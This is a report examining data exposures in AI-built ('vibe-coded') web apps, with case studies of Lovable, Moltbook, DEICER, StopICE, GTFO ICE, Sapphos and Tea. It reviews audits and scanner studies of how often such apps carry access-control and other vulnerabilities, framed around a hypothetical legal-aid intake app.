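Linkable, a site made with the app builder Lovable, turned LinkedIn profiles into web pages. In March 2025 Matt Palmer, who worked at Lovable's rival Replit, found that he could retrieve the email addresses of about 500 people who had used the site. *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) attributes the exposure to missing row-level security. The publishable key was also visible, but Palmer soon realised that this was by design.

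Palmer and a colleague then checked 1,645 projects from Lovable's showcase and found inadequate rules in 170 of them. The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and keys to other services. The two looked only at home pages and did not sign in, so they would have missed apps that show everything to anyone who creates an account. Palmer had a commercial reason to criticise Lovable, but the finding had independent support. On 14 April another engineer posted that he had got into several sites Lovable recommended and, as Albergotti reports, had found home addresses and the amounts of people's debts in 47 minutes.

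Palmer had emailed Lovable on 21 March. The company confirmed receipt but, by his account, never answered. On 24 April it released a security scan that, according to Palmer, checked only whether a policy existed, not whether it was correct. The intake app would pass such a scan with the policy that lets any signed-in user read everything.

Linkable, which a Lovable employee maintained, was still open a month later. Its rules now appeared to restrict signed-in users, but Palmer could get around them by sending requests without signing in. He could also add a record marked as paid without paying.

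On 29 May the flaw entered the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-48757. NVD's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025), the entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes an insufficient row-level security policy that lets attackers without an account read or write "arbitrary database tables of generated sites". INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), the entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists a critical severity score of 9.3.

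Both entries also record that Lovable disputes the flaw, arguing that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting the data in their own app. This argument has some merit, because the right rules depend on what an app is for, and only the legal-aid group knows whether applicants may see one another's cases. But it is hard to reconcile with what Lovable had told its users. In April it wrote that a site built with its service was "pretty much guaranteed to be secure", and that it would help keep apps secure "even if you don't know anything about security". It also acknowledged that a badly configured Supabase database could expose data, and suggested a human security review for sensitive data, but a volunteer who believed the promise would have had little reason to arrange one.

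Albergotti thought Lovable's real mistake was this communication, not the vulnerability. The company replied on X that it was "not yet where we want to be in terms of security" and was committed to improving. Supabase (2026), the database host, similarly wrote in a review of its security work that it secures the platform and that each customer remains responsible for the security of their app. That leaves a volunteer who can't read SQL responsible for the security of the intake app.

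### Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post and chat. Its founder said publicly that he had not written "a single line of code" for it. In January 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz browsed the site as ordinary visitors and within minutes found a publishable Supabase key in the page's code. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that row-level security would have made the key harmless, but Moltbook had none.

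The database therefore gave anyone with the key much the same access as an administrator. It exposed 35,000 email addresses, 4,060 private conversations and 1.5 million tokens, each enough to take over an agent's account. Some of the conversations contained keys to OpenAI accounts, which people had shared assuming the messages were private. A caseworker's note in the intake app might likewise contain the password to a client's email account.

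With Wiz's help, Moltbook's team secured the database in four rounds of fixes, a little over three hours after the first contact. The first round protected the tables with the agents' keys and the owners' details, and the second protected the private messages. Wiz then discovered that anyone could still edit any post on the site and, after the team fixed that, found more open tables, one of which held 29,000 email addresses. Although Wiz traces the problem to one configuration setting, the team had to get that setting right for every table, and for changing records as well as reading them. A group that asked its assistant to "make the cases private" might end up with a protected case list but open caseworkers' notes, or with phone numbers that strangers couldn't read but could still replace.

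As far as these accounts show, neither Moltbook nor the sites in Lovable's showcase were apps for at-risk people. The same mechanism can expose data in such apps, because the database applies the same rules whatever the records contain.

### Safer defaults and their limits

Supabase has since made this mistake harder to make. By January 2026 it was automatically turning on row-level security for tables created in its dashboard, the website where customers manage their databases. It also emails project owners when a table lacks row-level security. But coding assistants often create tables by running SQL instead, and row-level security is automatic for those tables only if the owner switches on a separate rule.

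Supabase announced a larger change in April. *Tables not exposed to Data and GraphQL API automatically* (2026) says that the company will stop granting access to new tables by default, so the API cannot reach a new table until someone adds a grant. This became the default for new projects in a gradual rollout from 30 May, and Supabase planned to extend it to existing projects on 30 October. Existing tables keep their grants, so if an app went online in 2025 with an open case list, the list stays open until someone fixes it.

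Supabase explained that when the company started, a person reviewed each change to a database and turned on row-level security along the way. Now, it said, AI agents also create tables, often without anyone reviewing the changes.

The new default protects tables that someone forgot to secure, but an assistant can still open one on purpose to make the app work. If a grant is missing, the database returns an error with a hint that includes the command for adding it, and that command may give access to `anon`. Supabase intends the hint to help agents correct themselves, and tells them to turn on row-level security and write policies in the same step. An agent that runs the command but skips those precautions gets the page working but leaves the table open.

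Examples written for learners can have the same effect. Handsontable's *Server-side Supabase*, a tutorial from a company that makes spreadsheet components, turns on row-level security and then adds a starter policy called "anon full access", which lets everyone read, add, change and delete records. It tells readers to replace this policy with proper rules at a later step. Someone who stops before that step leaves the records unprotected, even though row-level security is on and a policy is in place.

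### Checks that exist only in the browser

The volunteer might ask the assistant to hide the case list from anyone who isn't a caseworker. The assistant can do this in the page's code, which then shows the list to caseworkers and an "access denied" message to everyone else. This works on the screen, but the code runs on the visitor's own device, and the visitor can change it or bypass it by sending a request directly to the database. Only the database or a server can control what data leaves the group's systems.

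Developers were making this mistake before they had AI. Johannes Ullrich, the dean of research at the security training institute SANS, called it "not just a vibe-coding issue" in *Securing Firebase* (Ullrich, 2025), which discusses a Google database service that web pages can use directly. As a traditional web developer, he wrote, he would never have thought of letting users connect to his database. When tools encourage this, detailed rules in the app become meaningless once someone bypasses the app. AI now lets many people who have never heard of the problem build such apps.

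Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told Albergotti that the best practice is not to let users access the database directly. Instead, a server checks what each person may see and sends only that, as a postal worker delivers letters to a house instead of letting people search the post office for them. Stamos said that developers can get direct access right, but that their odds are "extremely low".

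Adding a server doesn't by itself make the intake app safe. Servers often use the secret key, which bypasses row-level security. In that case, if the server code doesn't check whether the sender is a caseworker, the database's policies won't block the request. Someone still has to write that check, but a server lets them put it in one place where visitors can't tamper with it.

### Secret keys and public files

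Anyone who finds a secret key in the page's code can bypass every policy described above. Supabase now blocks its newer secret keys in browsers, so an assistant that puts one there will usually produce an app that visibly fails. But an attacker can still copy the key and use it from another tool. The older master keys, which Supabase planned to retire by the end of 2026, still work in browsers and stay valid until the owner disables them, even after the owner has created new ones.

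A naming mistake can expose a secret key. In some popular web frameworks, a setting whose name begins with `NEXT_PUBLIC_` becomes part of the page that visitors download, while the same setting without the prefix stays on the server. Once a secret key has been on a public page, the group has to cancel it and create a new one, because anyone who saved a copy can keep using it even after it is deleted from the code.

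The policies on `cases` don't cover the photos of identity documents, which are in file storage. According to Supabase's *Storage Buckets*, the containers that hold uploaded files are private by default. In a private container, policies control who can open a file, and the app can create a link that works for a limited time. If the photos fail to appear on the caseworkers' page, making the container public will fix the display at once. But if a caseworker then forwards a photo's link to a colleague, anyone who later receives that link can open the photo.

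### Apps that are public by default

An app without a login exposes what it displays even if its database has no flaw. In May 2026 the Israeli security company Red Access told Axios that it had found 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other items made with Lovable, Replit, Base44 and Netlify, about 5,000 of which contained sensitive corporate data. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that some of the tools made apps public unless users changed a setting, and that search engines listed many of the apps. Red Access described one app that contained conversations with patients at a long-term care facility for children and another that contained a hospital's patient complaints. Axios confirmed that several apps were exposed, including one that held a company's full customer service conversations.

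The app builders objected to this account. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that users choose whether an app is public and can change the setting with one click. Base44 said that two of the apps were public because their owners wanted them to be, and both Base44 and Lovable complained that Red Access had not given them the addresses they needed to investigate. The total of 380,000 certainly includes many apps that, like the intake form, are supposed to be public. The caseworkers' page is supposed to be private, but a volunteer who publishes it together with the form may choose one setting for both.

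The project behind an app can also be public. The Stack's *Lovable spews user data* reports that Lovable had made projects and their chats private by default by December 2025. In February 2026, while reorganising its permissions, the company accidentally made the chats of public projects accessible again. A researcher who reported the problem in March said that Lovable then protected new projects but left older ones exposed. He said that 48 days after his report he could still retrieve the complete source code of an older project that its owner had edited ten days earlier. If the volunteer had pasted real cases into the chat to fix a display problem, the policies on the `cases` table would not have protected those copies.

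## What has happened to apps made for activists and at-risk communities

Hackers have attacked several apps made for activists and at-risk people, and other such apps have exposed personal data to anyone who knew where to look. AI's role in these failures is mostly unknown. There is good evidence of heavy reliance on AI tools for only one builder, Rafael Concepcion, and published accounts don't explain how hackers got into his projects. The other cases are still relevant to AI-built apps because they show who exploits security failures and how hard it can be to learn what they took.

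### DEICER

Concepcion taught multimedia storytelling at Syracuse University. Brendan Koerner profiled him for WIRED magazine in *Opposing ICE Might Save the Country. It Could Also Ruin Your Life.* (2026). Early in 2025, Concepcion visited a Mexican grocery whose best customers had gone into hiding. He then began building an app to teach immigrants their rights when ICE agents stop them. According to Landymore, in *ICE Foiled At Every Turn By One Vibe Coding Man*, he heavily used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and ElevenLabs, which generates speech. He worked mostly between midnight and dawn in his parked pickup truck.

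Concepcion had more technical background than the volunteer who made the intake app. Koerner writes that he spent two decades around the edges of the tech industry, where he answered support calls for IBM, oversaw software training for a German e-commerce company and wrote guides to Photoshop. Longreads, a site that recommends magazine articles, repeats WIRED's description of Concepcion as a "lone vibe coder". Koerner doesn't say how much of the code Concepcion read, so the label may not fit in its strict sense.

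In April 2025 Border Patrol agents detained the son of a chef Concepcion knew, even though the young man had a pending asylum case. Concepcion decided that teaching people their rights was too timid and turned the app into DEICER, which let anyone report ICE agents by placing a pin on a map. Nearby users received an alert with details such as photos of the agents and their vehicles. He launched it on 28 July. More than 3,000 people downloaded it within days, and he received so many death threats by email that he began shopping for a bulletproof vest. DEICER had about 30,000 users in early October, when Apple removed it along with ICEBlock. A web version stayed online.

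Before the launch, Concepcion worried that the government might make Apple hand over a list of the accounts that had downloaded the app, but he went ahead anyway. He later came to believe that most of DEICER's users were sympathetic observers rather than immigrants. The grocer told Koerner that the immigrants she knew warned one another in private WhatsApp groups and didn't use apps made by outsiders. If he and the grocer were right, a leak from DEICER would have exposed more activists than undocumented people.

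### OJO Obrero

Siembra NC, an immigrant-rights group in North Carolina, liked DEICER's design but distrusted the way such apps handled reports. Its senior strategist, Andrew Willis Garcés, told Koerner that most of them were "rumor mills" that added to people's anxiety. The group hired Concepcion to make a version called OJO Obrero ("look out, workers"), in which volunteers would check each report before it appeared. Koerner doesn't name any AI tools used for this version, but Concepcion very probably used AI for it too, since it grew out of DEICER and by December he was paying more than $3,000 a month for AI subscriptions and hosting.

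Siembra NC checks reports thoroughly. On the app's page, it asks people to call its hotline only if they have seen the activity themselves. If they saw it within the last ten minutes, the group sends trained volunteers to look. Staff and volunteers also seek photos, video or recordings, and confirm detentions with lawyers, relatives or ICE's online detainee locator. Most reports take at least 24 hours to verify, and Enlace Latino NC's *Worker's eye* says that some take several days.

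This delay meant the map couldn't give live warnings, which were Concepcion's main reason for building DEICER, but it also prevented opponents from filling the map with invented raids, as critics feared could happen on ICEBlock. Verification also creates sensitive records. A volunteer who calls a detained man's wife to confirm his arrest learns her name, her number and probably something about her immigration status. The public map doesn't need these details, but the group may have them in a notebook, an inbox or a spreadsheet.

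Accounts of the launch differ. Enlace Latino NC dates it to July 2025, while The Nation (2025) puts it on the day before Border Patrol agents arrived in Charlotte in November. Koerner writes that the app was still in testing on 15 November, when Concepcion saw an Instagram video in which Siembra told the public to use it. The group probably had an early version online for months and began promoting it widely only when the agents came. WFAE's *New app tracks immigration enforcement movements in Charlotte* (2025) described it to local radio audiences two days later.

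Concepcion didn't think the app was ready. Its map came from another company, which charged for each request for map data. During testing the app had sent about 3,000 requests a day. As news of the operation spread that day, the number rose to 75 million. The site crashed, and Concepcion, who was unemployed, had to pay the map company's $8,000 bill himself. At the same rate, a day of testing would have cost about 32 cents, so the earlier bills would not have alarmed him.

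Nobody's data leaked, but people lost the map on a day when they badly needed it. A spending limit would have capped the bill, although it might also have switched the map off. An opponent could deliberately cause the same trouble with a program that loads the map repeatedly. It isn't clear that AI contributed to the failure, since experienced developers also underestimate traffic, but someone who had run a busy site would have been more likely to ask what a sudden rush of visitors would cost.

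Concepcion soon got the site working again, and Siembra assigned 30 volunteers to check the many incoming tips. Within days the group was telling people about patterns in the agents' behaviour, such as often stopping white work vans. Garcés said this helped people think about how to stay safe. He had an interest in the app's success, but his account is still the best evidence here that such an app can help a civil society group.

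### The attacks of January and February 2026

On 30 January 2026, subscribers to the alert network StopICE received texts claiming that their information had gone to the authorities. Legal Insurrection's *Hackers Ruin Anti-ICE Website's Day* (2026), a gleeful account on a conservative website, describes a similar message in red letters on the StopICE site. The message called the network's developer, Sherman Austin, a "terrible coder" and then described Concepcion as another.

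On the morning of 2 February, Concepcion found that hackers had got into all his anti-ICE projects. People who had registered for DEICER received a push notification that read, "Your information has been compromised and sent to the FBI, HSI, and ICE." One of the alleged attackers wrote on X that the aim was to stop people from publishing the identities of federal agents.

The notifications prove that the attackers could send messages as DEICER, but not that they had any user's name. An app needs only push tokens to alert all its users, and anyone who takes over the sending account can do the same. This is consistent with Concepcion's statement that he didn't store users' personal data. But the attackers copied something, because an X user posted screenshots from Concepcion's files. 404 Media's *Hackers and Trolls Target Wave of ICE Spotting Apps* found little evidence that hackers had given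 data to the government.

Users had no way of knowing this. An undocumented worker who read the notification had to decide whether to sleep at home that night, whether or not the claim was true. The attackers could therefore frighten people out of reporting or seeking help without stealing any records. *Hacked App Part of US/Israeli Propaganda Campaign Against Iran* (Schneier, 2026) discusses another use of this tactic, in which intruders turned a popular Iranian prayer app into a channel for propaganda. Schneier suspected a government, though nobody had claimed responsibility.

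AI's role is hard to judge because no one knows how the attacker got in. Every project was lost at once, which suggests a compromised password, server or secret key that the projects shared, and that can also happen to a professional who writes every line by hand. A flaw that the AI tools repeated in each app could also explain the loss.

Concepcion suffered the most visible harm. The X user who posted the screenshots alleged that "millions in dark money" had paid for DEICER, and others demanded his arrest. Fox News included the allegations in a story about a "shadow network of anti-ICE scouts". Concepcion sold photography equipment to pay for home security cameras. Siembra NC, afraid of exposure, stopped working with him. An immigrant justice nonprofit in Massachusetts had also sponsored a version of DEICER, so several groups depended on one exhausted man who was running short of money.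 An attack on any of his projects could leave all of them without a developer. Koerner doesn't report any arrests or deportations resulting from the hack.

Peisner (2026), in *This Programmer Wants to Use Your Phone to Fight ICE*, describes StopICE's builder, Austin, as a programmer and longtime activist whose network had gained more than half a million subscribers since February 2025. Whether Austin used AI is unknown. Rumours on social media claimed that the data of over 100,000 people had gone to federal agencies, which StopICE denied. According to CyberInsider, the operators said that they did not collect names, addresses or precise coordinates, and that the attackers had been baited with fake data and keys. They admitted only that a software update had briefly exposed some temporary file names. They also said they had traced the attack to a server linked to an agent of US Customs and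 Border Protection (CBP), an accusation that rests on their word.

Cimpanu (2026), in *StopICE blames hack on "a CBP agent here in SoCal"*, reports that Austin attributed the texts to an attack on the API of a company that carried the network's messages. Only people who had turned on an optional location feature were affected. Such an attack could explain how strangers sent texts from what looked like the StopICE number, but it doesn't settle whether they saw subscribers' phone numbers. A text-alert network cannot work unless it or its carrier holds those numbers. Some users thought the attackers had faked the sender's number, but the attackers would still have needed to know which numbers to text. Even if StopICE is telling the truth about names and addresses, it could have exposed the phone numbers of people who wanted warnings about ICE.

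During the same week, hackers claimed to have reached the database of Eyes Up, an app where people store videos of immigration raids, and said it had no authentication. They gave videos new titles such as "I LOVE ICE", and 404 Media reports that they tried to wipe uploads. Cimpanu could not find a statement from the app's makers. The videos are meant to be evidence of abuses, so deleting or relabelling them would do damage even if they were all already public.

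### Sign-up lists left open

The evidence of exposure is stronger for GTFO ICE, a website for organising against planned immigration detention centres. Miles Taylor, a former chief of staff at the Department of Homeland Security, promoted it on national television on 28 April 2026. Raw Story's *'Learn the hard way'* (2026) reports that about three days later Data Republican, an X account with a large following on the political right, predicted that the site would suffer for its weak security "tomorrow". The next day the account announced that the site had exposed its sign-up data.

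SC Media's *Miles Taylor’s ‘GTFO ICE’ project allegedly exposed personal data of 17,662 users* describes an API that didn't check who was sending requests or limit their number, so a program could have downloaded the whole list of names, email addresses, phone numbers, postal codes and sign-up times. The API reportedly stayed open for at least 12 hours after someone notified Taylor.

People who had signed up then received texts and emails containing details they had typed into the form. The activist group Hagerstown Rapid Response's *Did You Sign Up for GTFOice.org and Later Receive a Suspicious Text* (2026) quotes one message that claimed the data had gone to the FBI, HSI and ICE and called Taylor and his co-founder "terrible coders". Unlike the DEICER notification, these messages show that somebody had obtained at least some users' details. The figure of 17,662 people affected originated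 with Data Republican, and Raw Story could not verify the number. Taylor declined to answer the outlet's questions, and as of 9 May the organisations behind the site had given users no meaningful public explanation.

It is also unclear who took the data. Data Republican's owner told Raw Story that she had not accessed user data and didn't know who had sent the messages. She had also posted that "everything" had been turned over to federal agencies, and didn't answer when asked why. Two other accounts posted the names of eight users. One of them, which had published screenshots from Concepcion's files, also denied accessing any data. The insult about coding appeared in the attacks on StopICE, DEICER and GTFO ICE, so the same people may have been involved, or later attackers may have copied earlier ones.

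Taylor had been Google's head of advanced technology and security strategy, according to Dallas Express' *Trump ‘Removal Party’ Prank Site Sparks Data Leak, Threat Questions* (2026). His experience didn't prevent the exposure, though it is unknown who wrote the code or whether they used AI. Data Republican alleged that UndoTrump.org, which Taylor's organisation had promoted, ran on the same server and had the same flaw. The April Fools' site had reportedly collected more than 4,000 sign-ups, including political messages. The newspaper did not verify the alleged database. If the allegation is correct, strangers could read a list of the president's opponents collected through a prank site.

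On the opposite political side, the conservative activist Jason Sheppard founded Cancel the Hate after the shooting of Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Its website invited people to report the names, locations and employers of anyone accused of criticising Kirk. Straight Arrow News found that a flaw in the companion social app let strangers retrieve users' email addresses and phone numbers, even if they had turned on its privacy settings. Saltman summarises the investigation in *“Cancel the Hate” app leaked user data*, a post for a company that sells privacy tools.

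This case is better confirmed than most. A security researcher supplied a sample of data from 142 users and showed that the flaw also let strangers delete accounts. Journalists created an account to test this and lost access to it. The app went offline within hours of their enquiry. The description of the case in Saltman's post doesn't mention AI.

The leak affected the people who had joined the app, one of whom said they received a surge of emails asking for donations. The people reported through the app faced a separate danger, because even a secure version of Cancel the Hate would have collected their names and employers without their consent. The project's stated aims included "outing" its targets, and Sheppard claimed more than 38,000 reports in the first 30 hours.

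### Two dating apps and the blame placed on AI

The best-documented case outside the United States is Sapphos, a Brazilian dating app for lesbians made by a small team led by women. On 8 September 2025, users reported that they could retrieve other people's personal data. One described downloading photos, names, dates of birth and the selfies women had submitted to prove their identity. A name and a photo from this app are enough to out a woman whose family or employer doesn't know she is a lesbian.

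The flaw was an insecure direct object reference, a kind of broken access control in which an app returns any record whose number someone requests. In the intake app, an applicant who could open case 212 would only have to change the number to 213 to read a stranger's story. BornCity's *Vibe Coding Fail*, a blog post that draws on reporting by the news site The Record, reports that the makers first described an attempted attack by malicious people and suggested that a group of men was behind it. They later admitted a security lapse. They denied that any identity documents had leaked, but screenshots on social media contradicted them.

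Sapphos took the service offline on 9 September and deleted its user database. It emailed about 17,000 users to tell them and refunded those who had paid. Deleting the database prevented further leaks from it but could not erase copies that strangers had already saved.

BornCity presents all this as a vibe-coding disaster, but its evidence is a post on X, and it admits to having little information. The makers don't appear to have confirmed using AI. The flaw doesn't prove that they did, because programmers were making this mistake long before AI could write an app.

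Many commentators wrongly blamed vibe coding for a leak at Tea, an American app where women share warnings about men they might date. In July 2025, about 72,000 images, including some 13,000 selfies and identity photos, leaked from an old file store that anyone could open. Some of the photos contained the coordinates of where they were taken, and people used these to make maps of Tea's users.

The programmer and blogger Simon Willison disagreed. In *Official statement from Tea on their data leak*, he points out that the company traced the problem to a system holding data from before February 2024. AI was nowhere near able to build such an app then, so people must have made the mistake. The argument is convincing for the first leak, although the dates come from Tea, which had an interest in presenting the breach as a leftover from its early days.

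They don't cover the second breach, which 404 Media confirmed within days of the first. It exposed more than a million private messages, some of them sent that same week. Tea had said the first incident did not involve anyone who joined after February 2024. That may have been accurate, but a woman who took it to mean her messages were safe would have been wrong. Willison's account doesn't show whether AI wrote any of the code behind the second breach.

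### Cases that reach the public

These cases are known because someone, usually an attacker or a researcher, made them public. A government that secretly copied a legal-aid group's case list would have no reason to tell the clients, and a group that discovered a leak might keep quiet to avoid scaring people away. The known cases therefore overrepresent conspicuous attacks on prominent apps, most of them connected to the American fight over immigration, and include very few small groups with private client lists.

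Information about AI use is also incomplete. Concepcion talked openly about his tools, but other builders may have used the same ones without saying so. The cases include only one clear example of an AI-built app under attack, and there is no count of the apps that were never breached, so they cannot show whether AI makes such apps more or less safe. They do show that politically hostile people look for flaws in these apps, and that a group may have very little time to find a mistake after launch. GTFO ICE's exposure became public four days after Taylor's television appearance.

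The table sorts the apps by what is known about AI use.

| AI use | App and maker | What happened | What remains disputed or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-built | DEICER, by Rafael Concepcion | Hackers sent false notifications and copied files | How they got in, and whether they took users' data |
| Very probably AI-built | OJO Obrero, by Concepcion for Siembra NC | A rush of visitors crashed the site and produced an $8,000 bill | Whether AI-written code contributed |
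| Not AI-built | Tea, first breach | An open file store leaked about 72,000 images | Little, though the dates come from the company |
| Unknown | Tea, second breach | More than a million private messages leaked | Whether AI wrote any of the code involved |
| Unknown | StopICE, by Sherman Austin | Subscribers received threatening texts | Whether attackers obtained phone numbers or other data |
| Unknown | Eyes Up | Hackers renamed videos and tried to delete uploads | Whether the database lacked authentication, as they claimed |
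| Unknown | GTFO ICE, promoted by Miles Taylor | Users received threats containing their own details | How many people it affected, and who took the data |
| Unknown | Cancel the Hate, by Jason Sheppard | The app leaked emails and phone numbers, and strangers could delete accounts | How many users' details strangers copied |
| Unknown, though critics blame vibe coding | Sapphos, by a small Brazilian team | Users could retrieve one another's personal data | Whether the makers used AI, and whether identity documents leaked |

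## How often generated apps are vulnerable

To estimate how common the flaws are, researchers have to check every app in a set chosen without knowing which are unsafe. Those who have done this report anything from one flaw for every three apps to about six per app. Much of the variation arises because some counted flaws that a person had confirmed, while others counted scanner warnings, pages that anyone could open, or failures on programming exercises. All the figures come from AI-built apps or AI-written code in general, not from a sample of civil society apps.

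### An audit of 200 live apps

The strongest evidence is the 2026 audit by Deng and colleagues. They searched GitHub, a website where programmers publish their code, for traces of two coding tools, Claude Code and Lovable, and found 74,800 projects. They removed tutorials and projects that were trivial or enormous. Of the rest, they kept only projects in which AI had written the first version, at least 90% of the recorded changes and at least 90% of the lines of code. This left 9,041 projects, nearly all web apps. Of the web apps, 984 were online, and the researchers chose 200 of these at random.

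Two AI coding agents each reviewed every app twice, using a different set of security instructions each time. The reviews produced 11,150 reports. The researchers merged duplicates and removed flaws that AI had not introduced, which left 2,125 candidates. Another AI agent traced each candidate through the code and tried to trigger it with a harmless request to the live app. Two of the researchers then independently examined the remaining candidates and counted a flaw only if both judged that an attacker could exploit it. They confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities, a little over half of the 2,125 candidates.

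The team also checked whether the process had missed any flaws. Two outside security researchers reviewed 20 of the projects without seeing the reports and found no additional flaws. The process also found 95.7% of the published flaws in Juice Shop, a practice app.

Of the 200 apps, 182 (91%) had at least one vulnerability. The 200 were a random sample of 984, so the rate among all 984 could be somewhat different, with a standard 95% interval of about 86% to 94%. That interval accounts only for chance in the sampling and doesn't cover apps that could not have been sampled, such as those whose code is private.

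An app counts toward the 91% even if it has only one minor flaw, so severity matters too. Of the vulnerabilities found, 18% were rated critical, 47% high, and only 9% low. These are shares of flaws rather than of apps, and one app can contribute a dozen. The vulnerable apps had a median of six flaws each.

Broken access control, the flaw most relevant to the intake app, affected 64% of the apps (interval about 57% to 70%). About three-quarters of these flaws were in server code, where a volunteer clicking through the pages would not see them. Injection affected 54%. In an injection attack, someone types a command where the app expects ordinary text, and the app carries it out. Just over half of the apps had authentication failures.

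Suppose three local chapters of the legal-aid group each release their own intake app, and each app independently has a 64% chance of broken access control. Each app then has a 36% chance of not having the flaw, so the chance that none has it is 0.36 × 0.36 × 0.36, or about 5%, and the chance that at least one does is about 95%. In practice the chapters might use the same app builder and copy one another's descriptions, so their apps would tend to either all have the flaw or all lack it. The chance of at least one flawed app would then fall towards 64%, but the chance that all three are flawed would rise.

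Even a simple app, such as a form and a case list, can have vulnerabilities. In the audit, apps with up to 5,000 lines of code had 2.1 on average, compared with 12.4 in those with more than 20,000. But only 15 apps in the sample were that small, and two flaws are still enough to expose every case. The small apps also had more flaws per thousand lines than the large ones, at 0.85 against 0.22.

The audit is also limited to two tools, Claude Code and Lovable, and to projects whose owners published the code and wrote at least a short description of it. Deng and colleagues established that AI had written nearly all of the code, but not whether the person giving the instructions could program. Some of the builders may have been software engineers. The main findings were similar for both tools, which makes it less likely that one bad tool explains them.

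The method is also partly circular, because Claude Code helped audit apps it had written. It might have missed its own typical mistakes, or been unusually good at spotting them. The second auditing agent and the human reviewers reduce this problem, although the reviewers had also written the study and designed the process they were checking.

### What scanners count

Security companies have published scans of many more apps, usually with less checking of each result. Symbiotic Security's *We Scanned 1,072 Vibe Coded Apps, 98% Had Security Flaws!* (2026) reports on scans of live sites made with Lovable, Replit and similar tools. All the sites used Supabase, as the intake app might. They averaged 5.9 findings each, the same as in the audit, but the findings themselves were very different.

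| Severity | Share of the flaws confirmed by Deng and colleagues | Share of Symbiotic Security's findings |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 18% | 7% |
| High | 47% | 11% |
| Medium | 25% | 31% |
| Low | 9% | 39% |
| Informational | Not used | 12% |

The 98% in the title includes every site with any finding, and half of the scanner's findings were rated low or informational. Scanners use "informational" for details worth knowing that may not be weaknesses. About one site in six (16%) had a critical finding, which is a more useful figure for a group deciding whether to worry.

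Automated findings can also be wrong. *Hunt Them All*, a study by the security company Trend Micro, used AI to examine more than 19,000 MCP servers, which are programs that connect AI systems to other tools and data. Only 4.1% of the vulnerabilities the AI identified were exploitable. A much larger share of the audit's candidates was confirmed, perhaps because its researchers had already merged and filtered the reports. In both projects, unchecked output would have exaggerated the problem.

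A cautious scan can miss vulnerabilities. The security company Escape scanned about 5,600 apps and reported more than 2,000 vulnerabilities, over 400 exposed secrets such as keys, and 175 cases of exposed personal data, including medical records and bank account numbers. That is roughly one vulnerability for every three apps, about a sixteenth of the audit's rate. TechTarget's *Research shows the vibe coding security crisis CIOs can't ignore* says Escape covered 1,400 apps, but Escape's *Methodology* gives 5,600.

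The rate is low because Escape tested cautiously. Its tools read the code each site sends to visitors, mapped the requests the site accepted and avoided anything that might disrupt it. The company kept only findings it could confirm with high confidence and describes the result as a lower bound. Most of the weaknesses could be exploited without an account. This kind of scan can find a case list that strangers can read, but it could easily miss one that anyone can read after signing up.

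Escape's sample has a further drawback for civil society groups. About 4,000 of the apps came from Lovable, many from a directory where builders announce their work, so the sample favours apps that their builders wanted people to find. Escape also left out sites it could identify as related to health or education, fields in which many charities work, because it thought it improper to probe them.

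### Apps that anyone could open

Red Access, the Israeli company that reported 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other items in May 2026, looked instead for pages that displayed private information to any visitor, whether or not the code had a flaw. News accounts of its results differ. According to Axios, about 5,000 of the items contained sensitive corporate data. Christian's *Vibe Coded Apps Are Spilling Users’ Personal Information* summarises a WIRED report in which 5,000 apps had almost no security and 40% exposed sensitive data.

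Red Access wrote in an article contributed to The Hacker News (2026), a cybersecurity news site, that roughly 5,000 of the 380,000 items looked corporate, and that more than 2,000 of those held sensitive corporate, operational or personal data. The 40% is therefore 2,000 out of 5,000, and Axios seems to have applied the description of the 2,000 to all 5,000. According to TechTarget, the exposed material included financial records and keys to other services. In what Red Access called a meaningful number of cases, anyone who opened the web address became an administrator.

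Neither the 40% figure nor the share of all 380,000 items, about 0.5%, is the chance that a generated app leaks. The 40% covers only apps that looked like business tools, because Red Access was studying unauthorised use of AI by its customers' employees. The 380,000 items include ordinary public websites. They might also have included a volunteer-run clinic's case list without anybody checking what it held.

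The app builders disputed what the count meant and criticized how Red Access had handled it. A spokesperson for Wix, which owns Base44, told Axios that a publicly accessible app is no more evidence of a breach than a visible web page is. Security Boulevard's *Thousands of Vibe-Coded Apps Exposing Corporate, Personal Data* (2026) reports that Masad, Replit's chief executive, complained of getting less than 24 hours' notice before Red Access spoke to the press. He also pointed to two security products Replit had recently released. Lovable said it was investigating, but told WIRED that "how an app is configured is ultimately the creator's responsibility". Netlify did not reply to Axios.

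Wix's argument is sound for most of the 380,000 items. It is less convincing for a hospital's patient complaints, which no owner is likely to have published on purpose. Some of the apps Axios had viewed were no longer accessible within days, after the companies learned of them, which suggests that at least those owners had not meant them to be public. Red Access sells a product for monitoring this kind of activity, so it had a reason to make the problem sound large. It did not give Lovable or Wix the addresses, and others cannot check its total without them.

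### Tests on programming tasks

Researchers also give AI models programming tasks and test the code they write for vulnerabilities. Every model gets the same tasks, so the results are easy to compare, but they cover pieces of code rather than finished apps.

The security company Veracode has run such a test repeatedly. In its latest round, it gave 11 new models 80 tasks, each of which a model could complete safely or unsafely. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) gives an average pass rate of 56%, compared with 55% in the first edition. Almost all the code was free of syntax errors. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored highest in this round, at 68%, but GPT-5 Mini had scored 72% in an earlier round (Veracode, 2025).

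The 44% figure applies to individual pieces of code, so it doesn't show how many generated apps are unsafe. An app contains many pieces of code, and one bad piece can be enough to expose its data, while many others have nothing to do with security. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) also tested the models on their own, without security instructions or the agents that normally run and correct their code, so the test conditions differed from those in an app builder.

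Results also varied widely by type of flaw. The models passed 83% of the tests for SQL injection, an attack on databases, but only 15% for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets their own code to run in someone else's browser. In the intake app, a hostile applicant could type such code into the box for the story. If the app didn't neutralise it, the code would run when a caseworker opened the case and could send the rest of the list to the attacker. Veracode's summary gives results for four kinds of flaw, but not for broken access control, the most common in the audit.

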